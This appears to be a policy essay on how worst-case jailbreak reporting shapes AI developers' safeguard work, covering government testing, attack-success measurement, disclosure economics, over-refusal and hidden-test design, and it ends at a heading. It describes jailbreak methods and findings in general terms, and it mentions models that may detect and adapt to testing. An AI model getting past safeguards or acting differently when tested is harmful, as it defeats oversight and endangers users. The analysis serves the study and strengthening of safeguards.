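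A single worst-case finding occupied some of Anthropic's senior technical staff for almost three weeks. If the company was right about the severity, much of that effort went into blocking behaviour that users could freely get from other models, but if the NSA was right, it fixed a more serious vulnerability. Anthropic responded quickly because the government had taken its most advanced models off the market. Bove notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and faced the risk that the government could switch off its models again. If the same finding had appeared in a published table, without a government order, it might have led to a routine update.

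Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before Amazon's finding and the export controls, so neither can explain that decision. It may have expected close scrutiny, or judged Fable 5's abilities dangerous enough to need the extra people. Anthropic says it did so because the model's hacking skills made it uniquely attractive to malicious users.

On 3 July, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold and that the company was in daily technical discussions with the government about its release. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks later. The discussions may have strengthened its safeguards, although GPT-5.5 had withstood the same attacks without such discussions. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks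 across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

### What else could explain the pattern

The strongest alternative to the idea that worst-case reporting attracts effort is that capability thresholds do. Anthropic introduced its layered filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed its own with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Each company had decided that it couldn't rule out, or should prepare for, a model that gave serious help with biological weapons. OpenAI's work on hacking followed the same pattern in 2026. If thresholds drive effort, a domain's safeguards should improve sharply when a model crosses one, whether or not anybody publishes a worst-case result.

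Thresholds and testing aren't fully separate, though. A company that must show its safeguards are strong enough needs somebody to attack them. A threshold could therefore affect safeguards through testing, even if testing isn't the original reason for working on them.

Government testing could also explain the gains, even without published scores. AISI reports attacks to developers and helps fix the weaknesses they exploit, and CAISI and the NSA examined Anthropic's new filter before its release. SecureBio's private report to OpenAI also led to a change in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. These cases are evidence that worst-case testing improves safeguards, but much weaker evidence that publishing the results does, because the developers acted on results the public hadn't seen.

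The severity of the harm could also lead developers and testers to the same subjects. A biological weapon could kill far more people than a fraud, so developers and testers who simply wanted to prevent harm would both focus on biology, even if neither influenced the other. In the two-domain example, which involved no tester, the best split favoured the rare domain once its failures were harmful enough.

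Fear of liability explains the pattern less well. Timm and colleagues cite a report of a Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT assist mass shooters. Victims are more likely to sue over actual violence than over a hypothetical pandemic, so fear of lawsuits should have strengthened safeguards against ordinary violence at least as much as those against biological weapons. AISI broke one model's safeguards on "other" harms in 10 minutes, which suggests it didn't, although Davies doesn't list the harms.

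Developers may also publish worst cases mainly where their safeguards are already strong. Suppose a developer's safeguards take five hours to break in biology, one hour in hacking and 10 minutes each in fraud and harassment. If it publishes only the biology result, its safeguards will have held for five hours in the published subject and an average of 27 minutes in the others. To a reader who later learned all four results, publication would seem to have greatly improved the safeguards, even though the developer chose what to publish after doing all the work. AISI's and FAR.AI's results largely avoid this problem because outsiders chose the subjects, and FAR.AI published bad results alongside good ones.

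FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two companies' models and none in the others'. The severity of biological weapons risk and public attention to it can't fully explain this difference, because the weapons are equally dangerous whether Grok or Claude helps to make them, and public attention reaches every developer. Something inside the companies must matter too, such as how strictly each applies its own thresholds, how much it spends on safeguards, or how much over-refusal it will accept.

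### A comparison that would separate them

The best test would randomize which worst-case results are published. An independent tester could choose a dozen subjects that do roughly equal harm and that no company threshold covers, such as different kinds of fraud. It would use secret attacks to measure how much effort it takes to break each developer's safeguards in every subject. It would then divide the subjects into thirds at random, publish the results for one third, send the results for another privately to the developers, and keep the rest to itself. A year later, it would repeat all the measurements with new attacks of equal strength.

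Let *G* be the average factor by which the cost to break rises in a group of subjects. Then:

effect of publishing = *G*(published) / *G*(reported privately)

effect of telling the developer = *G*(reported privately) / *G*(kept secret)

Suppose the cost to break starts at $100 in every subject and rises to $1,000 in the published subjects, $500 in the privately reported ones and $200 in the secret ones. The rise from $100 to $200 would have happened without publishing or private reporting. Private reporting would then have multiplied the cost by 2.5, and publishing would have doubled that. Because the tester assigned subjects to the groups at random, differences in severity, liability or thresholds would be unlikely to explain the gaps between groups, and the developers could not have published only their best results.

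The comparison could still mislead if work on one subject affected the others. A developer might take people off the secret subjects to fix the published ones. The secret subjects would then improve less than they would have otherwise, and the trial would overstate the benefit of publication. If the developer improved a general filter instead, all three groups would get stronger, which would hide part of the effect. Including a few developers that receive no results would help detect both errors. The trial would also have to leave out the subjects that people worry about most, because a tester can perhaps justify withholding a working fraud jailbreak from a developer for a year, but hardly one for biological weapons.

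FAR.AI's leaderboard allows a rougher comparison without such a trial. According to Timm and colleagues, developers had concentrated on biological weapons and hacking, but FAR.AI also published results for explosives. Before publication, Grok got no better at resisting attacks seeking help with explosives between versions 4.3 and 4.5. If later versions improve sharply on explosives, and more than on a comparable subject that FAR.AI doesn't cover, capability thresholds would be a less convincing explanation than they are for biology. We still wouldn't know how much of the improvement came from publication, because FAR.AI also gave xAI the unredacted results.

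## What goes wrong when the worst case is the headline figure?

The benefit of publishing worst cases will remain uncertain until someone runs such a trial. The possible harms are easier to describe, and some already appear in research results and in how developers treat people who find jailbreaks.

### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity ("conceptual coherence"), and each must measure it accurately ("measurement validity"). Breaking the first condition is like comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate.

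Jailbreak researchers quite often use the worst case as their headline figure. One team reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and that a rival attack succeeded on 31%. The team counted its own attack as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the rival's figure came from a single answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

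Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a small Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They made each request 50 times, on a setting that made the model's answers very random, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition may explain most of that jailbreak's apparent power.

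The second condition fails when a judge makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models succeed, and an AI judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. On one model it recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the other it recognises 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, which gives 46%. The second model would seem clearly safer, although the two are equally easy to break.

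*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge. The researchers tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests and three ways of judging the answers. The success rate for attacks that used less widely spoken languages was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with an AI judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

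The number of attempts mattered too. On the model Vicuna, an attack that reworded requests beat one based on fiction by 64% to 32%. When the researchers allowed the fiction attack five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. With fewer searches, the rewording attack also explored fewer ideas, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

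These reversals concern attacks, but most readers of a system card want to compare models, and the results for each attack allow that too. For each model, the next table gives the mean success rate of the eight attacks, followed by the rate of the most successful one.

| Way of judging | Mean, Llama 2 | Mean, Qwen3 | Mean, Vicuna | Strongest, Llama 2 | Strongest, Qwen3 | Strongest, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
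| No refusal phrase | 45% | 74% | 87% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% | 60% | 58% | 80% |
| AI judge | 10% | 23% | 47% | 30% | 50% | 100% |

Averages also depend on the judge, with Llama 2's mean ranging from 10% to 45%, but they put the three models in the same order every time. The order under the strongest attack changes slightly. Qwen3 ties with Vicuna under the first method and is ahead of Llama 2 by one request in 50 under the second. The 92% for Llama 2 also comes from the language attacks, which succeeded on only 2% of requests according to the AI judge, so the highest rate can reflect the judge's largest error. However, three small models are weak evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judges against an independent set of human labels.

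A tester can avoid most of these problems by using the same attacks, number of attempts and judge for every model, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack, which would expose the kind of error in the 60% and 46% example. A developer deciding what to fix may not need a comparison, because one confirmed jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red-teaming from their criticism.

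### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

A worst-case figure also depends on how hard people search for failures, and publishing it may give a developer a reason to search less. Economists have studied a similar problem with product tests.

In disclosure theory, a seller that knows its product's quality will usually reveal it, because buyers assume the worst about a seller that stays silent. The seller with the best product discloses first, then the second best, and so on. Dranove and Jin's survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* lists the assumptions behind this result, including that sellers already know their own quality. A seller that hasn't tested its product may stay silent without hiding a bad result.

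According to the survey, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) both showed that when sellers can choose whether to test their products, a duty to publish the results can lead them to test less. A drug company, for example, might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the results.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give a numerical example in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A product costs nothing to make and causes its buyer harm worth either 4 (with a probability of 25%) or 6 (75%). 90% of buyers value the product at 5, and the other 10% value it at 7. Each will pay up to this value minus the harm they expect. A test that reveals the true harm costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the rest.

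| Profit per potential buyer | Firm must publish | Firm may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Without testing | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| After a good test result | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After a bad test result | 0.100 | 0.129 |
| Expected profit with testing, before its cost | 0.325 | 0.346 |
| Gain from testing | 0.175 | 0.218 |

After a good result, the firm sells to every buyer at a price of 1. After a bad one, a firm that must publish can sell to only one buyer in ten at that price, so it earns 0.1 per potential buyer. If the firm may stay silent, buyers can't tell it from firms that never tested. They expect harm of 5.71 from a silent firm, so it can charge that one buyer in ten 1.29.

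If firms must publish their results, the gain from testing is 0.175, less than the cost of the cheapest test, so no firm tests. If they may withhold results, the gain is 0.218, and the half of firms with cheap tests run them. Buyers then learn about some of the safer products, and society is slightly better off (0.163 against 0.150, after paying for the tests).

The duty can also be the better rule. If the probability of low harm is 80% instead of 25%, firms with cheap tests run them with or without the duty. The duty then raises the benefit to society from 0.70 to 0.79, because buyers also learn about bad results.

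Less testing isn't always a loss either. In Shavell's earlier model, sellers who are free to stay silent spend too much on testing, so requiring them to publish the results is desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, reply that this requirement no longer gives the best outcome if sellers know more than buyers before they investigate, as AI developers almost certainly do. Tougher enforcement won't necessarily help. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller may disclose less often when the damages rise or when it is more likely to get caught.

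A worst-case headline figure gives developers another reason to stop searching for attacks, even if they always run some tests. Suppose each new type of attack has a 10% chance of being a universal jailbreak. A developer that tries five types has a 41% chance of having to report one, and a developer that tries 20 has an 88% chance. Testing more prompts of the same kind makes an average more precise but doesn't tend to raise it, so a developer judged on its average has less reason to avoid extra testing.

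Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to publish would do no harm if the government could also control how much firms test. In practice, regulators seldom know enough to do that well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Another remedy is strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product causes. Buyers then don't need to know the risk, so a duty to publish makes no difference. But strict liability works poorly for the largest AI harms, which no company could afford to pay for.

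The most practical answer is probably to let outsiders do some of the searching for worst-case failures. For example, a developer can't improve its rank on FAR.AI's leaderboard by testing its own models less.

### How developers receive bad news

Searches by outside researchers help only if the results reach the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have nowhere safe to send their results. Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, so they know the problem first-hand but are not neutral.

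OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have their work graded against criteria they can't see. Under Anthropic's terms, participants can't discuss even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed without its consent. If an attack works on several companies' models, it isn't clear whether the person who found it may warn the other companies.

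Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automatic reply. The email included partly blacked-out evidence that the jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI was concerned about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it.

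Self-grading is more closely connected to the choice of headline figure. If a developer advertises that nobody has found a serious jailbreak, it has a reason to grade the next one as minor. In Gleave's experience with FAR.AI, developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

Anthropic has different disclosure rules for hacking and weapons jailbreaks. Anyone may report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The weapons programme allows none of this without Anthropic's permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than severity does, because the open hacking channel came after the export controls on Fable 5.

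Another explanation is that secrecy is easier to justify for weapons. Software companies have decades of practice in fixing a flaw before its finder publishes it, but no patch can protect people from a leaked recipe for a pathogen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing too early could do serious damage, but they object that the secrecy continues after the flaw is fixed. They would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential, let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has had time to respond, and allow reports to governments and other affected developers at any point.

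Developers may also stay silent to avoid helping competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab whose warning about a dangerous capability also signals its progress. In the model, more advanced labs withhold warnings more often because they lose more when a rival speeds up in response. A subsidy for reporting produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. This effect is probably weaker for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak report usually reveals less about a company's research.

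All this is evidence that developers discourage or mishandle some bad news from outsiders, but not that they search less for problems themselves. Anthropic doubled its staff working on cyber safeguards before it released Fable 5, and OpenAI has moved towards jailbreak tests that allow an attacker several attempts.

### Blocking an attack without blocking its relatives

When a developer accepts a report, it can block that exact attack or try to block every attack that works the same way. Suppose an attack has 200 working variants and a tester reports five of them. A narrow patch blocks only those five, while a broader filter trained on them blocks 180, including the five reported.

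The reported attacks fail after either fix, so a score based on known attacks improves equally. But after the narrow patch, 195 variants still work, so almost any variant an attacker tries will succeed. After the broader fix, an attacker picking variants at random would need about ten tries. The narrow patch is also likely to be cheaper and to block fewer harmless requests, so a developer judged on known attacks has good reasons to choose it.

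There is little direct evidence on how often patched jailbreaks return in a slightly different form. The nearest comparison comes from GPT-6 Astra, which improved much more on OpenAI's own prompt-injection test than against attacks Gray Swan curated.

Google's related reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If they are right, a developer that settles for a narrow patch does so by choice rather than because of a technical limit.

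David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, made a broader complaint after resigning in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes him as saying that finding problems and then improving the guardrails "guarantees periodic failures". That criticism applies to any developer that waits for failures, whatever figure it publishes. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

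Testers could make narrow patches less attractive by holding some variants back. If the tester in the example kept 100 variants secret and tried them after the fix, all 100 would still work against the narrow patch, but only about ten would get past the broader filter. The developer would then get more credit for the broader filter.

### What broader blocking costs harmless users

Broader filters also have a downside, mainly for people who meant no harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

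The same arithmetic applies to the invented developer introduced earlier. In a million of its ordinary conversations, 25 contain a request for help with biological weapons. Suppose one filter catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other conversations. It blocks about 23 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter catches 99% but wrongly blocks 1%. It blocks about two more harmful conversations and 9,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 4,000 more harmless conversations for each additional harmful one.

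That might be worth accepting to stop someone who could really build a weapon. But most of the burden would fall on a small group, such as biologists, who would run into the filter repeatedly.

A refusal rate also doesn't count the legitimate requests a model wrongly refuses. But a worst-case score could lead to more of these refusals. Once a developer has blocked the obvious attacks, it can improve its score only by blocking the remaining ones, which are often the hardest to tell apart from legitimate requests.

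Badly chosen test prompts add to the pressure on developers to make models refuse too much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Ten were about political activities, and the researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of these, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. Answering such prompts raises a model's attack success rate, so its developer could lower the rate by training it to refuse them.

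The amount of over-refusal today's users face is hard to estimate. The 16% rate for OpenAI's o3 dates from April 2025, and Anthropic's more recent estimate for Fable 5's filters doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. Anthropic hasn't given a rate for the extra false alarms from the filter it added after the export controls.

The obvious remedy is to publish an over-refusal rate beside every worst-case result, with both measured on the same version of the product. Developers often test the model without its outer filters, so a developer could report low over-refusal for the unfiltered model and strong resistance to attack for the filtered one, although no customer could get both at once. The harmless requests used to measure over-refusal should also come from people who work close to the forbidden subjects, since a filter for biological weapons will seldom block a request for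 a recipe.

### Harm without an attacker

Most worst-case tests of safeguards assume that someone is trying to defeat them. Image researchers drew criticism for focusing on a kind of attacker who rarely exists, and a headline jailbreak figure could similarly distract from users who aren't attacking anything. Someone in a mental-health crisis, for example, may get a harmful reply on the first try without seeking one.

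In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied two of the rates to the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. By February 2026 there were more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The update gave no new rates, so the last column applies the October rates on the assumption that they still held.

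| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, October 2025 | People, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some people belong in more than one row of the table. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change considerably. More importantly, the table counts people who may be in distress, not people whom ChatGPT treated badly. If ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, that would be 12,000 people a week.

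The two-domain example shows how changing the headline figure might affect them. Switching from an average to a weakest-domain score raised the failure rate in the common domain from 0.05% to 0.5%, because effort moved to the rare one. With 1.2 million people each having one such conversation a week, harmful replies would rise from 600 to 6,000 a week. Those failure rates are invented, but they illustrate how a neglected failure can affect thousands of people even when it occurs in a small percentage of conversations.

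OpenAI worked to make its models safer for these users in 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped it write and grade responses, and it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It estimates that responses falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in real use, depending on the subject. OpenAI had reasons to act besides its own measurements, including a lawsuit by the family of a teenager who had killed himself. A court later grouped several mental-health cases against the company together in California.

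Problems continued in October 2026, when the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). That month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that a safeguard meant to warn parents had not worked. The people who build and test these systems may be badly placed to foresee such failures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that red teams made up mostly of adult technical professionals look for failures that people like themselves can imagine.

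Far more people are exposed than OpenAI estimates to be in acute distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. The share was almost half among those with severe psychological distress.

A worst case can also occur without an attacker. OpenAI's mental-health tests use conversations chosen because models are likely to handle them badly, so the tests are closer to a worst case than to ordinary traffic. The next table compares the results of those tests with OpenAI's estimates from real conversations.

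| Subject | Acceptable responses on hard tests, before and after | Fall in failures on hard tests | Estimated fall in failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% |

Results improved both on the tests and in real conversations, although the tests showed a larger gain than the conversations did in two of the three subjects. Clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of the responses they graded, so small differences mean little. Still, hard tests can direct effort towards ordinary users if developers write them about ordinary users. A weakest-category score that included psychosis and suicide alongside weapons and hacking would give a developer a reason to keep working on all four.

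## Which forms of reporting would direct effort better?

A weakest-category score rewards improvement only in the categories it lists. Image researchers concentrated on one kind of attack and carmakers on one side of the car, and a published list of subjects would give an AI developer the same reason to ignore everything else. Several other designs might do better. It helps to compare them by imagining a developer that cares only about its published results, since one that also cares about harm needs less outside incentive to reduce it.

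### Tests drawn at random

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator that may know of fewer tasks than the developer it is judging. A task here can be anything with a score, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. Society cares about a large set of tasks, *F*, and gives each task *f* a weight μ(*f*), with the weights adding up to 1. If *f*(θ) is the score of model θ on task *f*, the model's value to society is:

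u(θ) = Σ μ(*f*) × *f*(θ)

The evaluator announces how it will test, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator then runs the test.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer loses no reward by doing badly on everything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list and any sensible way of scoring it, there is some set of tasks and weights for which the developer's best choice differs from society's. Their proof adds one important task that isn't on the list and that favours a different model from the one the score rewards. This shows that a fixed list can misdirect effort, but it may do little damage where work on the listed tasks carries over to the others.

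In the alternative design, the evaluator keeps its list secret, draws one task from it at random and bases the reward on that task alone. The developer has to guess which task will be drawn. If it gives task *f* probability π̃(*f*), its expected score is Σ π̃(*f*) × *f*(θ), which is society's formula with the developer's beliefs in place of society's weights. The developer therefore works on every task it thinks might be on the list, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of. A carmaker that suspected IIHS might crash-test the passenger side would have strengthened that side whether or not IIHS had such a test.

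The loss to society depends on how far the developer's beliefs are from society's weights. Truong and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, TV(μ, π̃) = ½ Σ |μ(*f*) − π̃(*f*)|, which is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have no task in common. If *B* is the most that the score on any one task can differ between two models, then:

loss ≤ 4*B* × TV(μ, π̃)

This is because, by the developer's own beliefs, its chosen model θᴹ scores at least as well as society's best model θ\*. Society can therefore prefer θ\* only because its weights differ from those beliefs, and the loss is at most Σ [μ(*f*) − π̃(*f*)] × [*f*(θ\*) − *f*(θᴹ)]. The second bracket is never larger than *B*, so the loss can't exceed 2*B* × TV. (The published proof is looser and gives 4*B* × TV.) If society weights three tasks at 50%, 30% and 20% and the developer expects 40%, 30% and 30%, TV is 0.1. The loss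 is then at most 0.4*B* by the published bound and 0.2*B* by the tighter one.

Random tests don't automatically protect against rare failures, because society's goal in this model is itself an average. Truong and colleagues suggest that μ could be the chance of encountering a task in the general population. In the earlier two-domain example, if a tester drew prompts at random from a pool that was 99% common-domain prompts, the developer would neglect the rare domain as much as under an average score. To account for severity, each task's weight has to be its frequency multiplied by the harm of failing it. If the rare domain supplies 1% of harmful requests and a failure there does 1,000 times as much harm, its share of the total weight is 10/(10 + 0.99), or 91%. The tester should then draw about nine in ten prompts from the rare domain, and the developer should expect that.

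Secrecy also fails if the model can detect when it is being tested. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recall that Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. They warn that an AI model can similarly adapt to test conditions without anyone instructing it to.

### How repeated tests leak

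A score based on one task is mostly luck, so an evaluator will want to draw more. But in the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what kind of thing the evaluator asks. Suppose its beliefs start out equal to society's weights, which is the best case, and it updates them by Bayes' rule. After seeing *m* tasks, it gives a weight of *m*/(*m* + |*F*|) to the pattern it has observed, where |*F*| is the number of tasks in the full set, and the rest to its original beliefs. The bound becomes:

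loss ≤ 4*Bm*/(*m* + |*F*|)

With 1,000 tasks and 50 drawn per round, the bound is 0.19*B* after one round, 0.92*B* after six and 1.04*B* after seven. But the loss can never exceed *B*, because it is a weighted average of the differences in score on individual tasks, and none of those is larger than *B*. The bound is therefore uninformative once 4*m* is at least *m* + |*F*|, which happens when *m* reaches a third of |*F*|, or by round seven here. The tighter version would remain informative until round 20. In the long run the bound approaches 4*B*, but the loss does not, although Truong and colleagues write that it does.

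The proof also assumes that the developer holds its original beliefs firmly, as if it had already seen |*F*| tasks. If it held them as loosely as if it had seen 100 tasks, the published bound would be uninformative within the first round.

The actual loss can be small even when the bound is uninformative. Truong and colleagues ran simulations based on the answers of 48 AI systems to MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and let the evaluator use only questions that tested four of them. Developers that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample questions came close to society's best model under a random test, but fell well short under a published test, however many questions it contained. Over 200 rounds of random testing, leakage lowered the model's value, which ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55, by at most about 0.006. Gains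 in one exam skill may carry over to other skills more than gains in one safeguard carry over to other safeguards, so leakage could lower the model's value more in safety testing.

An evaluator can counteract leakage by adding the subjects it has been missing, which it might learn about from incident reports or from audits of its own coverage. In the simulations, the loss then rose for a while and fell again. If the evaluator shifts a share ρ of the test's weight to newly discovered gaps in each round, and σ is the standard deviation of scores between tasks, the suggested number of tasks per round is:

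*k*\* = σρ|*F*| / (√(ρ|*F*|) − σ)

With 1,000 tasks, a σ of 0.5 and a ρ of 10%, the formula gives about five tasks. An average over five pass-or-fail tasks would have a standard error of around 22 percentage points, which is too large to rank two good developers. Five isn't a precise recommendation, because the formula adds the variance of a score to a bound on a loss as if they had the same units. But there is still a conflict between readers, who need many tasks for a reliable score, and the evaluator, who needs to reveal few.

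Frequent correction is also hard to keep up. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a well-known public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Outsiders can't easily audit a private test either. And a tester who uses a developer's commercial interface has to send the developer the prompts, so the developer could study the test afterwards unless an agreement forbids it.

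### When to announce what will be tested

Secrecy can backfire if the tester covers too little. The economist Edward Lazear compared exams to speed traps in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). If there are few police and their positions are secret, drivers may speed on every road. Announcing where the police are at least stops speeding on those roads. If there are many police or the fine is high, secrecy works better because drivers slow down everywhere.

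The same reasoning applies to a developer that needs safeguards in ten subjects. Suppose proper safeguards cost it 20 per subject, and a published failure in a subject it neglected would cost it 100.

| Subjects tested | Expected cost of neglecting a subject, if the tester keeps them secret | Subjects protected if secret | Subjects protected if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
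| 3 of 10 | 30 | 10 | 3 |

A less capable developer might have to spend 40 per subject. It would then protect three subjects if three tests were announced, but none if they were secret. Lazear similarly concluded that pupils who find learning hard do better when they know what the exam will cover, while stronger pupils can face a vaguer one. For AI, this suggests announced minimum tests for developers with weak safeguards and hidden tests for the leaders. The analogy leaves out the danger that attackers can also learn from an announced list which subjects a developer has little reason to protect.

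A tester can also announce every subject but conceal how much each will count. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employee who has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. If the employee also knows the reward for each task, they can concentrate on whichever pays better for the effort. An employee who dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will carry the larger reward will work on both as insurance.

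These opaque contracts produce more balanced effort than transparent ones, but they expose the employee to more risk for the same total effort. They are most attractive when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the employee has only a mild preference between them. Safeguards meet the first condition, since strong protection against hacking doesn't make up for weak protection against biological weapons. They may not meet the second, because some subjects are much easier to defend than others. The effect also depends on the developer being cautious, because one indifferent to risk would divide its effort according to the average of the weights it thought possible.

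### Credit for partial improvement

Hidden tests determine where a developer looks, but a developer that can't yet pass them also needs a reason to improve, which an attempt curve provides. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of goals an attacker achieves against the number of repeated requests, because this distinguishes a system that rarely fails on a single attempt from one that also withstands repeated attempts. They would report the severity of the output and the resources the attacker used separately, because a single combined figure hides which one changed.

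Judging a developer on only one point of the curve would skew its priorities. Halving the failure rate of a prompt that breaks on 50% of attempts improves its single-attempt result by 25 points but makes almost no difference within 100 attempts, because the prompt will still break. For a prompt that breaks on 1% of attempts, halving the rate improves the single-attempt result by only half a point but cuts the chance of a break within 100 attempts from 63% to 39%. A developer judged on one attempt therefore has more reason to work on its weakest prompts, while one judged on 100 attempts has more reason to work on prompts that are already fairly strong. Publishing the whole curve gives the developer credit for both kinds of work.

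Reporting cost to break can also reward a developer for searching for attacks, provided the published figure accounts for how much the developer searched. Suppose two developers draw attacks at random from the same large pool, at $10 per attack. The first tries 100 and finds no universal jailbreak. The second tries 1,000 and finds one.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tried | 100 | 1,000 |
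| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |
| Largest share of the pool that could work (95% confidence) | 3.0% | 0.47% |
| Average tries an attacker would need, at least | 34 | 211 |
| Cost to break, at least | $340 | $2,110 |

If the headline were the number of jailbreaks found, the first developer would look better and would have been wise to stop testing early. The second developer looks better, despite its bad news, when the headline is the lower bound on cost. A duty to publish gives developers an incentive to avoid testing, and this headline removes much of it, but only if somebody else chooses the pool of attacks. A developer that could choose its own pool would fill it with weak attacks.

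Hours of work are a looser measure of search effort. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that one of its defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. That April, AISI found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The systems were different, but the testers' skill matters as well as their time, so a report should also describe who searched and what access they had.

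### A minimum standard

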